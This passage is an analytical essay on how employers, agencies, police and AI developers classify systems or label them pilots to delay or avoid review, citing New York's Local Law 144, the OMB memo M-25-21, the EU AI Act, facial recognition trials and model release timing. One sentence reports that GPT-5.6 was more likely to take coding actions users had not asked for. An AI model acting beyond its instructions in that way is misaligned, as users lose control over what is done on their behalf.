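DCWP had relied mostly on complaints. In June 2025, then-Commissioner Mayuga told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). But job seekers often can't tell whether an employer used a tool, let alone how much weight it carried. And when the Comptroller's auditors called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

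DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors identified at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, including doubts about whether the companies' auditors were independent and used sound methods. DCWP did not use its own workbook for such reviews or ask for the help available from the city's technology office.

The comparison shows that DCWP missed problems in published audits. It provides little evidence about self-classification, because all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. Neither DCWP nor the auditors who rechecked its work examined companies that had decided the law didn't cover them. An employer with a flawed audit on its website was therefore easier to catch than one that had published nothing.

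DCWP responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first point is weak because the department had barely looked for such evidence. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. These include interviewing employers and asking them to demonstrate their tools, which could reveal how much employers rely on a tool's score. However, the department declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. *Null Compliance* interpreted the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the department has this power and rarely uses it.

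According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), DCWP now has a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The extra staff will affect self-classification only if investigators start questioning employers that have published nothing.

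### "High-impact" AI in US federal agencies

US federal agencies classify their own systems too, but they have to leave more of a record. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, set the current rules as director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memo is usually called M-25-21. It defines AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

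- a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including classified information.

An agency must test a high-impact system and complete an impact assessment before using it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, give affected people a way to appeal. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system. The memo gave agencies until April 2026 to comply and exempts some limited pilots.

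To make classification easier, the memo also lists 15 kinds of use, across eight broad areas, that agencies must presume to be high-impact.

| Area | Uses presumed to be high-impact |
|---|---|
| Physical safety | Safety-critical functions of infrastructure, emergency services, food safety and traffic control; robots, vehicles and machinery that could seriously injure people; hazardous chemicals and biological agents; building or testing equipment that would be dangerous if it failed |
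| Defence and security | Attack or active defence that could seriously injure people; access to government facilities and their security |
| Health care | Medical devices; diagnosis and treatment; allocating care under public insurance; health-insurance costs and underwriting |
| Policing and identification | Assessing individuals' risk, identifying suspects, forecasting crime, monitoring social media, and decisions on sentencing, bail or parole; picking people out by biometrics in public places |
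| Borders and trade | Risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry or residence; enforcing sanctions, export controls and investment controls |
| Benefits and services | Applications for loans, public housing and other critical services; continued eligibility; fraud detection; penalties |
| Federal employment | Hiring, pay, promotion, performance management, discipline and dismissal |
| Speech and translation | Blocking protected speech or limiting its reach; translation that is legally binding or directly informs a decision |

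An agency can still find that a listed use isn't high-impact. An official writes down the reasons and notifies the agency's Chief AI Officer, who keeps a central record and can reverse the finding at any time. The usual reason would be that the system's output is not a principal basis for the agency's decision. Software that transcribes job interviews, for example, is part of hiring, but it probably influences the result much less than software that ranks the candidates.

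Other cases are less clear. Suppose an agency uses AI to flag benefit claims that may be fraudulent, and an investigator examines each flagged claim before anyone loses money. The flag is the main reason for opening the investigation, but perhaps not for the penalty that follows. An official who considers only the penalty could conclude in good faith that the system is not high-impact. Under the memo, a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so the investigator's review does not determine whether this one is.

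The memo's wording also leaves unclear which systems need a written finding. It introduces its list as covering AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action, which is the same test that decides whether a system is high-impact. An official could therefore reason that a minor tool was never on the list and needs no written finding. But elsewhere the memo requires written reasons whenever a use in one of the listed categories turns out not to meet the definition, which suggests that the minor tool does need one. The second reading makes more sense, because under the first the requirement would apply to almost nothing.

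The US memo's trigger is narrower than Canada's, which covers any tool that assists an official's judgement. The memo also excludes software that follows only rules written by people. A spreadsheet like Chinook, with keywords chosen by officers, would probably be excluded on that ground, however much the keywords influenced decisions.

### Determinations and waivers

The Chief AI Officer may waive individual requirements for a high-impact system, but only with a written risk assessment showing that the requirement would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer can't delegate this decision, must renew the waiver each year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. A finding that a listed use isn't high-impact is easier to obtain, because a less senior official can make it and it needs no annual renewal. It also removes all the requirements at once.

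This gives an agency in a hurry a reason to prefer the finding to a waiver, although nothing in the memo shows that agencies do so. The Chief AI Officer is supposed to catch weak findings but is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. Vought also tells agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and to let officials at the lowest appropriate level accept risks.

Outsiders can check some of this. The memo requires each agency to publish a summary of every such determination and waiver, with reasons, or to state that it has none. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) explains how to publish the waivers and sets a deadline of 3 April 2026. If a system is too sensitive to list publicly, the agency must still include its waiver in a disclosed total. The guidance has no matching procedure for negative determinations. The memo is also unclear on whether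 OMB sees them all, because the text requires agencies to provide them on request, while a checklist at the end calls for annual reports.

Agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses, which for 2025 was due by 28 January 2026. Local Law 144 requires nothing comparable of employers. An inventory includes systems the agency considers low-risk and describes each system's purpose and outputs, so a journalist could find a tool that screens job applicants and ask why the agency did not classify it as high-impact. But agencies must answer the detailed questions on testing and impact assessment only for deployed systems they have classified as high-impact. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish inventories.

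The number of systems marked as not high-impact in these inventories is a poor measure of negative determinations, because most everyday office tools were never on the list of presumed uses. A useful count would cover only listed uses and compare the systems that officials exempted with those that stayed high-impact. Even a large share of exemptions could result from a broad list rather than evasion, so someone would still have to read the officials' reasons.

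Widely used commercial tools may not get their own entries. Agencies can report common uses, such as drafting documents or summarising long reports, as a group unless they have classified a particular use as high-impact. If an official decides that a program summarising benefit applications is an ordinary office tool, that decision can also remove much of the information an outsider would need to question it.

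### The EU AI Act's exceptions

The EU AI Act puts the decision mainly in the hands of the provider, usually the company that develops a system. The Act normally treats systems for its listed uses, such as hiring and credit assessment, as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. At least one of four conditions must also apply:

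- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate applications.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a finished document.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review. A school might use such a system to check whether a teacher's grades are out of line with their usual marking.
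- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing files or translating documents.

The preparatory exception is probably the easiest to apply too broadly. A provider might call summarising a file preparatory, although a summary can change the result, as in the earlier visa application example. To qualify for the exception, the system must also pose no significant risk.

No exception applies if a listed system profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their work performance, finances, health or reliability. A hiring tool that scores candidates on their likely performance therefore stays high-risk even if the employer gives the score little weight. Under this rule, the two New York employers in the earlier example would be using the same system, and it would be high-risk for both.

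Under Article 6(4), a provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before selling the system or putting it into use, and must show the document to national authorities on request. It must also register the system in an EU database. The Act's original 2024 text requires the entry to name the exception and briefly summarise the grounds for it. In November 2025, as part of a package to simplify digital rules, the European Commission proposed to drop the registration duty but keep the documentation duty. The European Parliament and the member states' governments did not accept this, and the amendments adopted in 2026 kept registration.

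Entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control systems go into a restricted part of the database that the public cannot see. Under the 2024 text, these entries also omit which exception the provider relied on and why. If an EU country's immigration service used a triage tool that its provider considered exempt, a rejected applicant or their lawyer could not see the entry, and a national authority would have to ask the provider for its reasons.

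Authorities can investigate how a provider classified its system, require the provider to make the system comply with the high-risk rules, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid them. The duties for these systems don't start until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how often authorities will use these powers.

### How the three rules treat a "no"

| | Who decides | Is a negative determination written down? | Is it published? | Who can challenge it? |
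|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The employer | Not required | Not required | Anyone can complain to DCWP, but there is no formal procedure for contesting the employer's view of the law's scope |
| US memo M-25-21 | An agency official | Yes, for uses presumed to be high-impact | A summary, subject to legal limits on disclosure | The agency's Chief AI Officer can reverse it; the memo gives the public no rights |
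| EU AI Act | The provider | Yes, before sale or use | In the EU database, but entries for policing and migration are restricted and omit the reasons | National authorities can overrule it, and anyone can complain to them |

The EU's rules are the strictest as written, mainly because an outside authority can overrule the provider. US federal agencies mostly keep their decisions internal, although OMB can ask to see them. New York City doesn't require employers to record their decisions, so even an honest, well-reasoned decision may leave an investigator with nothing to read.

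A filing duty only partly solves the problem, because a provider that never registers an exempt system is about as hard to find as a New York employer that posts no audit. But once an authority finds the system, the missing entry is itself a breach, so the authority doesn't first have to decide whether the system was high-risk.

### The case for letting operators decide

Self-classification is common well beyond AI, for good reasons. The operator can decide as soon as it knows what a system will do, whereas a regulator would first need to learn how the system works. Suppose a city has five specialists who can each settle two cases a week, or about 500 a year between them. If a thousand employers asked at once, the last would wait about two years, even though most of them might be using harmless scheduling software.

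The operator also knows facts that a regulator would struggle to discover. Under New York's test, whether the law applies depends on how much weight managers give to a score. Only the employer can observe that from day to day, and an official couldn't determine it from the software alone.

DCWP illustrates the shortage of expertise. Mayuga told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed Local Law 144 had given it no new resources to acquire that expertise. If the city had required DCWP to approve every classification in 2023, the department would probably have caused long delays or approved most applications with little scrutiny.

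Letting employers move out of scope may also have some benefit. *Null Compliance* acknowledges that New York's definition could encourage employers to rely less on automated scores. The law has changed how employers hire if their managers actually give more weight to interviews, but not if they only rewrite the description of their process, and an outsider can't tell which has happened.

These are strong arguments for letting the operator make the first decision, but weaker ones for keeping that decision secret. An employer that has honestly worked out that its tool carries less weight than an interview has already done most of the reasoning and could record it in a paragraph. A regulator with few staff could then check a random sample instead of approving every case. Publishing the record has more drawbacks, since it might reveal security details or attract lawsuits, and a large register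 is of little use if nobody reads it.

*Null Compliance* goes further and suggests removing much of the employer's discretion by covering any system that turns job seekers' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. An investigator could apply that test by looking at what the software produces. This rule would also require audits of some tools that hardly affect who gets hired, and employers that had described their use of the tool truthfully would bear part of the cost.

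## Pilots, trials and preview releases

An organisation that accepts a system needs a review can still delay the review by calling the system a trial. Canada's directive excludes systems in a test environment, which is reasonable because they make no decisions about real applicants. The US memo M-25-21 also exempts some pilots that do affect real people. AI developers have also released new models to customers, sometimes labelled "experimental", weeks before publishing a safety report.

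### Why rules exempt pilots

A full review needs evidence of how a system behaves in use, and sometimes only a trial can supply it. A laboratory test can measure how well software matches photographs of faces, but not how police officers will react to an alert on a crowded street. A rule that required such evidence before any use would prevent anyone from collecting it.

Exempting pilots also saves work. Suppose an agency tries ten tools and keeps two, and a full review takes 10 weeks. Reviewing all ten beforehand would take 100 weeks of work, 80 of them on tools the agency then drops.

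But a pilot that handles real cases can do as much harm as a permanent system, for example by wrongly cutting off a family's benefit. A trial may also grow from one office to ten without anyone deciding that it has become the normal way of working. If it has no end date, the review may never fall due. The longer a pilot runs, the harder it is to stop, because the agency has trained its staff, signed contracts and perhaps abandoned the old process.

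Keeping a pilot small limits the harm, but it also limits what the pilot can show. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 2% of men and 4% of women. A pilot with 100 of each would produce about two wrong flags for men and four for women, a difference that could easily be chance. The pilot would need about 1,100 men and 1,100 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical confidence. So a sensible exemption has to take into account what the pilot is meant to find out and how many people that takes, as well as whether the pilot is small.

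### Conditions in US and EU rules

M-25-21 lets an agency pilot a high-impact system without following all of the memo's minimum practices, such as an impact assessment. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the agency's Chief AI Officer must certify it. The agency must also let the people involved choose whether to take part where possible, and follow as many of the minimum practices as practicable.

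The EU AI Act generally exempts research and testing that take place before a system goes on the market, but not what it calls testing in real-world conditions. The details below come from Article 60 of the 2024 text, which covers systems for the Act's listed high-risk uses.

| | US memo M-25-21 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Limited, with no figure | The provider's testing plan must define the area and population |
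| Duration | Limited, with no figure | No longer than necessary and at most six months, with a possible extension of six more |
| Who approves it | The agency's own Chief AI Officer | A national authority, whose silence for 30 days generally counts as approval |
| Consent | People can opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to decide | Informed consent, with an exception for some law enforcement tests |
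| Record | The agency tracks its certificates centrally | An entry in an EU database, which the public cannot see for policing and migration |
| Other safeguards | The usual practices "where practicable" | Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output |

In the EU, a real-world test counts as a launch unless it meets all the conditions. A provider that lets a test run for two years has therefore put the system into service, and must meet all the Act's requirements for a finished high-risk system. Under the US memo, a pilot that is no longer "limited" also loses its exemption. But the memo sets no maximum number of people or months, so the official who approved the pilot also judges whether it is still limited.

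OMB requires agencies to list pilots in their yearly inventories, with the date each one started, so an outsider could spot a pilot that has been running for three years. But the inventory form has no field for a planned end date, and agencies don't have to answer its questions about testing and impact assessment for pilots. A pilot certificate is also less work for an agency than a waiver, because the memo doesn't require the agency to renew it each year or publish a summary of it.

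### Live facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police held ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Cameras scanned passers-by, and software compared their faces with a watchlist of people the police were looking for. The sites included the Notting Hill Carnival, a shopping centre in Stratford, and the streets of Soho and Romford. Fussey and Murray (2019), academics at the University of Essex, described the last six trials in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*. Fussey had watched those six from the control rooms and the street.

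| What happened to the software's matches | Number |
|---|---|
| Matches in the six trials | 46 |
| Matches eligible for analysis | 42 |
| Officers did not believe the match | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, who turned out to be someone else | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was correct | 8 |

The software was verifiably right in 8 of 42 cases, or 19%. Officers discarded the matches they didn't believe and stopped 22 people, of whom 8, or 36%, were correctly matched. With so few stops, the true rate for stops could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 57%, even if they were a fair sample.

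Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the force attacked the findings, although it had declined an offer to reply to a draft. According to Sky News, the police preferred to divide the errors by all the faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in a thousand. That rate and the Essex figures can both be correct. The police rate is the chance that a passer-by sets off a false alert. The Essex figures show how far an officer can trust an alert, which matters more to someone the police have just stopped.

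The force could argue that it needed a live trial to learn such things. But Fussey and Murray found that its plans dealt mainly with technical accuracy. They saw no clear plan for researching whether the technology was useful to the police, which is the kind of question that justifies trying it on a real street. Accuracy alone was easier to test safely. Researchers in Berlin had used a watchlist of volunteers, and American tests had measured performance in live conditions without police acting on the results.

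Combining research with police work also made consent nearly impossible. The force put up signs and handed out leaflets, and people reading a sign were usually still out of the cameras' range. But avoiding the cameras could mean anything from crossing the road to an 18-minute detour. Officers also sometimes treated avoidance as suspicious, so pedestrians who declined to take part could attract police attention, unlike volunteers who walk away from a medical study.

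Officers had been told not to rely on the software alone, and they rejected more than a third of its matches. Still, Fussey and Murray saw a "presumption to intervene". Whenever control-room staff radioed a description before they had decided whether a match was credible, officers on the street tried to stop the person. Because watchlists were out of date, the software also flagged some people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, and officers then arrested them for lesser ones.

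The force wrote several impact assessments, but the researchers found that these barely considered alternatives and gave no clear criteria for putting someone on the watchlist. The researchers thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful. The force still moved to regular operational use in early 2020, before the Court of Appeal had ruled on a similar trial in Wales.

The EU's exception for law enforcement lets police test a system without consent if asking for it would defeat the purpose of the test, but only if the test has no negative effect on the people involved. A test like London's would probably not qualify, because police stopped 14 people whom the software had mistaken for someone else.

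### Bridges v South Wales Police

South Wales Police led the testing of facial recognition for forces across the country. It used live facial recognition about 50 times at large public events between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged the force with support from the organisation Liberty. He objected in particular to the police parking a camera van in a busy shopping street in December 2017 and filming the entrance to a defence exhibition in March 2018.

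In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal described the force's deployments of facial recognition as "an ongoing trial". The force had assessed the system before and during the trial, so the dispute was about whether it had done enough. Bridges lost in the lower court but won on three of his five grounds of appeal.

The first was privacy, where the court found that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. One watchlist category covered people merely of possible interest for intelligence purposes. The use of the system therefore lacked a proper legal basis.

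The second concerned the data protection impact assessment. The UK rule for police has the same high-risk trigger as the EU's regulation, with no exception for trials. South Wales Police had written an assessment that explained how the system worked and acknowledged that it affected privacy. But the assessment wrongly assumed that the system complied with the right to privacy, so it did not deal properly with the risks.

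The third ground is the most relevant to pilots. British public bodies have a duty to consider how their actions might discriminate, for instance by race or sex. The force completed an "initial" equality assessment in April 2017, just before the trial, and never wrote another. The lower court accepted this because the force kept its deployments under review, which the court considered the right approach for a trial. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the duty "does not differ according to whether something is a trial process or not" and that, if anything, it is "all the more important" to gather information about discrimination before or during a trial.

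If the purpose of a trial is to learn about a system, the organisation should use it to find out whether the system discriminates, so the usual argument for exempting pilots is actually a reason to review them. South Wales Police couldn't check for discrimination because the software's manufacturer treated its training data as a trade secret. The judges sympathised with the manufacturer, but held that the police still had their own duty to check.

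The court's only remedy was a declaration that the force had broken the law. It did not forbid live facial recognition or find that the software was biased, and Bridges had not claimed that it was. It ruled more than three years after the force began its trial of the technology, and only because someone had brought a case. By the time a court establishes that a pilot needed a better review, hundreds of thousands of people may already have walked past the cameras.

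### San Francisco's Proposition E

In March 2024, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, which lets the police use new surveillance tools before the city has approved a policy for them. It received 54.09% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E*. Since 2019, the police had needed permission from the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, before using such tools, as Reason's *Proposition E Would Make It Easier for Police To Surveil San Francisco* explains.

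*Proposition E* (San Francisco Department of Elections, 2024) lets the police acquire or use a technology as long as they send the Board a proposed policy within a year. They may then keep using it unless the Board passes an ordinance rejecting the policy. Cabrera (2024) explains in *Implementation of Proposition E*, a City Attorney's office memo, that the year runs from purchase or first use, whichever comes first. If the police buy a tool in May and first use it in September, the policy is due the following May.

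The measure therefore delays the review and changes what happens if the Board does nothing. If the Board was too busy or divided to vote, the 2019 rule kept the technology out of use, whereas now it stays in use. Supervisors who want to stop a tool must also assemble a majority against something officers already rely on.

According to KQED's *Proposition E*, supporters argued that oversight can delay useful technology. That is a fair concern if approval takes months and a tool would help solve crimes in the meantime. A year of use could also give the Board better evidence than a sales presentation. But the clause doesn't require the police to measure anything during that year, limit how many people the tool affects, or start with one district.

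Drones and public safety cameras avoid even the later review because they are entirely exempt from the surveillance ordinance. Cabrera notes that this exempts drones used in vehicle pursuits from the ordinance's ban on facial recognition too. A public safety camera still needs a community meeting and a decision by the police chief. The Board can amend other parts of Proposition E, but not the one-year rule.

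### Gemini 2.5 Pro, an "experimental" release

For AI developers, a label like "experimental" has mostly affected when the public sees a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing a safety report. The launch post, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), called it "an experimental version" of the company's most intelligent model and said it had debuted at the top of a popular chatbot ranking.

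In 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House they would publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro "almost certainly" fell under this promise. The promise applied to public releases, and people were already using the model.

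Google argued in its defence that an experimental release comes before the real launch. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) reported that the company saw such releases as a limited way to gather feedback and planned to publish the report, which Google calls a model card, once the model was generally available. A spokesperson also told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before release. If so, the experimental label delayed the publication of the results but not the testing. Google called the claim that it had broken its promises "inaccurate", according to Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025).

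A reasonable wish for feedback before a full launch doesn't explain why Google could not publish the results of tests it had already done. General availability was not a reliable trigger at the time either. TechCrunch found that Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was generally available, also had no model card.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, reported that outside experts found it hard to judge the model's risks from what Google had published.

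By then Google was also selling the model. Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro* announced a paid "public preview" with higher usage limits, while the experimental version stayed free with lower ones. A footnote in a later model card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, says that Google was renaming the earlier "Preview" version "Experimental (03-25)". The two labels seem to have described different terms of access to the same model, not different stages of its development. Companies often rename products, so this is weak evidence of an attempt to avoid scrutiny. But it shows that a label like "experimental" may reveal little about how ready a model is or how many people can use it.

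### Deep Research and the Bing test in India

OpenAI had a similar delay a few weeks earlier with Deep Research, an AI agent that searches the web and writes long reports. Subscribers to its most expensive plan, ChatGPT Pro, got access on 2 February 2025. OpenAI published the system card on 25 February, when it extended access to cheaper plans. In the card, the company said it had run safety tests and internal reviews before the first launch.

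OpenAI's defence resembles Google's and has the same weakness. If the tests were complete on 2 February, OpenAI could have published at least a short account of them that day. Starting with fewer users reduces some risks, such as a flaw that affects one conversation in a million. It does less to stop a single skilled user from finding a way to misuse the model, because that person may well be among the first to pay for it.

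In an earlier case, Microsoft skipped an internal approval as well as a public report. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft safety board was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, which was still unreleased.

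Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand, though it approved them afterwards. Microsoft's explanation was mainly that the tests were small, and it may sincerely have thought them too minor to need approval, since software firms routinely try out changes on a small share of users. But the tests gave users in India an unreleased model before the board had a chance to object.

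The India test raises doubts about whether the review happened in time. The companies behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Research both say their reviews did, and the known delay is in telling the public. A late report matters less than a missing review, but outsiders can't easily tell which has happened until the report appears.

### Previews that come with a safety report

OpenAI, by contrast, published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June 2026, when almost nobody could use the models yet. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview of the three new models the same day. The US government had asked the company to begin with a small group of trusted partners.

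The card treats all three models as having "High" capability, the level that requires safeguards, in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. It also reports that on coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to take actions the user had not asked for, though it rarely did so. Outsiders could read the card before the models reached the general public.

OpenAI was still testing during the preview, and promised to update the card for the general release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, 13 days after the preview card. A full review needs evidence from use, and reporting in two stages is a practical way to handle this. The developer publishes what it knows when the first outsiders get access, then adds what it learns from the trial. The early report takes some effort, but much of the work is reusable.

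| Release | First outside access | First safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research, for Pro subscribers | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, "experimental" | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-5.6, limited preview | 26 June 2026 | 26 June 2026 | None |

Other developers have also published reports with their previews. Google released a model card with the preview of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and Anthropic did the same in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations. These examples suggest that practice has improved since early 2025, but they are well-known launches by three large companies. They don't show how often smaller developers still release first and report later, or how often the same three companies do so with less prominent models.

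California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report by the day they deploy a new frontier model. It defines deployment as making the model available to a third party for use, so labeling a release "experimental" would not by itself postpone the report. However, access doesn't count as deployment if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. That exception would be hard to apply to a preview that anyone can pay for. It is less clear whether it covers a preview for a few partners, who may be testing the model for the developer while also using it for their own work.

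## Adding to an approved system and splitting projects

An operator can sometimes add a capability to an approved system without another review by describing it as an enhancement of the original. An operator can also divide one large project into parts that each fall below the trigger. Either way, each step looks small even if the total is large. US courts have dealt with this problem in environmental cases since the early 1970s, and their usual remedy is to make the agency consider the parts together.

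### Project splitting in US environmental law

An agency that wanted to build 12 miles of road through a forest could describe it as 13 projects of about 0.9 miles each, in order to use an exclusion for projects less than one mile long. Each project would meet the length limit, but together they would clear the same trees as the full road. American lawyers call this kind of splitting "segmentation".

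In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality put the courts' approach into regulations. An agency could not treat an action's effects as insignificant "by breaking it down into small component parts". It also had to study connected and cumulative actions together. Actions are connected if they depend on each other, for instance if one can't go ahead without the other. Cumulative actions may be independent, but their combined effects are significant.

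*Thomas v. Peterson* (1985) shows how the rule worked. The US Forest Service planned a road to give loggers access to timber in an Idaho forest. It assessed the road alone, found no significant effect, and left the timber sales for later. A federal appeals court held that the road and the sales were connected because neither would have gone ahead without the other. In 2014 another appeals court applied similar reasoning to four upgrades to an existing gas pipeline. Federal energy regulators had approved the upgrades one at a time and had assessed one of them without considering the other three.

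Courts do accept some separate reviews. A bypass that would be worth building even if the agency never extended it has "independent utility", and the agency can usually assess it alone. Without a limit like this, an agency might have to study a whole road network before widening one junction.

The US rules have since narrowed. The Council's 2020 rewrite of its regulations kept the rule on connected actions but dropped the one on cumulative actions. The Council then withdrew the regulations altogether, effective April 2025, leaving each agency to follow its own procedures. In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The Court held that the regulator did not have to study the oil wells and refineries at either end, because they were separate projects. It also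 told judges to defer to agencies on where to draw such lines, within reason.

That ruling makes it harder for campaigners to win segmentation cases against agencies, but it doesn't let an agency cut one railway into 88 pieces. A 1976 Supreme Court decision still requires agencies to consider related proposals together if they are pending at the same time and would have a combined effect on a region.

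### Commission v Ireland

The best-known EU ruling on splitting projects concerns size thresholds set by Ireland. EU law requires an assessment of projects likely to have significant environmental effects, but lets member states set thresholds for some types of project. The dispute covered intensive farming of uncultivated land, new forestry and land reclamation, and peat extraction, according to The Irish Times' *Tougher laws to follow ruling on environment*. The European Commission argued that Ireland had set its thresholds so high that they undermined the purpose of the law.

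The Commission won case C-392/96 in September 1999 (European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999)). The court reasoned that if a country ignores cumulative effects, a whole class of projects can go ahead unassessed even though their combined harm is likely to be significant. The environmental news service edie notes that thresholds based only on size can also miss a small project that would do serious damage in a sensitive place.

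Suppose new forestry over 70 hectares needs an assessment, and ten neighbouring landowners each plant 60 hectares. Together they have planted 600 hectares without any assessment. One developer may have divided a plantation on paper, or ten farmers may never have discussed their plans. The court's reasoning applies in both cases because it depends on the combined effects, not on motive.

Court cases show that splitting happens, but not how often. It is easier to find evidence that developers choose a project's size to stay under a threshold. In England, solar farms above 50 megawatts used to need approval from the national government instead of the local council. Developers proposed so many farms just under 50 megawatts that the government acknowledged the clustering in 2024 and later doubled the threshold. The threshold determined who approved a farm, not whether its effects were studied,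 and a 49.9-megawatt farm is in fact smaller than a 60-megawatt one. The clustering still suggests that developers respond to a threshold much as the operators did in the earlier arithmetic.

### New York's police robot

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has had to decide whether its new surveillance tools are new technologies or additions to ones it has already disclosed. Under the city's 2020 Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, that decision determines how much the department must publish and when.

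The NYPD must propose an "impact and use policy" at least 90 days before it uses a new surveillance technology. The policy sets out what the tool can do, the rules for using it and who can see the data. The public then has 45 days to comment. For an enhancement or a new use of existing technology, the NYPD only has to publish an addendum, with no public comment. If an existing policy already covers the tool, the NYPD publishes nothing.

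The full process is fairly weak. The City Council can't reject a policy, and the NYPD's own lawyers review the comments. The first round attracted 7,819 comments, but the NYPD classed 95% of them as potential spam and said the rest were identical. When the NYPD skips the process for a tool, it therefore avoids a delay and some publicity.

An inspector general at the city's Department of Investigation audits how the NYPD applies the Act. In the first audit (New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report* (2022)), the inspector general found that the NYPD had largely complied. However, the inspector general objected to "grouping", or covering several tools with one policy. Grouping could let the NYPD place a new tool under an old policy and start using it immediately, without notifying the public.

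The NYPD had practical reasons for grouping its tools. Many of them do similar things, the department had only six months to write its first policies, and officers would have fewer repetitive documents to learn. The inspector general relied on the Act's reference to "a surveillance technology" in the singular. The 90-day wait for new tools would also be pointless if the NYPD could avoid it by grouping. But the Act did not explain when one technology becomes another. The NYPD rejected 14 of the audit's 15 recommendations.

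One of the grouped tools was Digidog, a 70-pound, four-legged robot that can climb stairs. The NYPD leased one for a pilot in 2021, listed it under "situational awareness cameras", and retired it that April after a public backlash. In 2023 it bought two of a more advanced model. The second audit, the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024), found that the new robots could do much more than the policy disclosed. Each had thermal cameras and an arm that can open doors and lift about 24 pounds. The NYPD had also bought a laser scanner that makes 3D maps and a sensor for hazardous gases. The department published no addendum, because the 2021 policy already mentioned Digidog.

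That policy disclosed that Digidog transmits pictures and sound, but not that it can move an object to see what is behind it. The policy also stated that there were no known safety issues, although the manufacturer's guide warns that the robot's joints can break or amputate fingers. Some of the information missing from the public policy would have reassured people, such as an internal guide's ban on officers arming the robot.

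Digidog was one of five tools that the NYPD introduced in 2023 without writing a new policy for any of them.

| Tool | Existing policy the NYPD relied on | Inspector general's view |
|---|---|---|
| Digidog | Situational awareness cameras, with no addendum | Needed its own policy |
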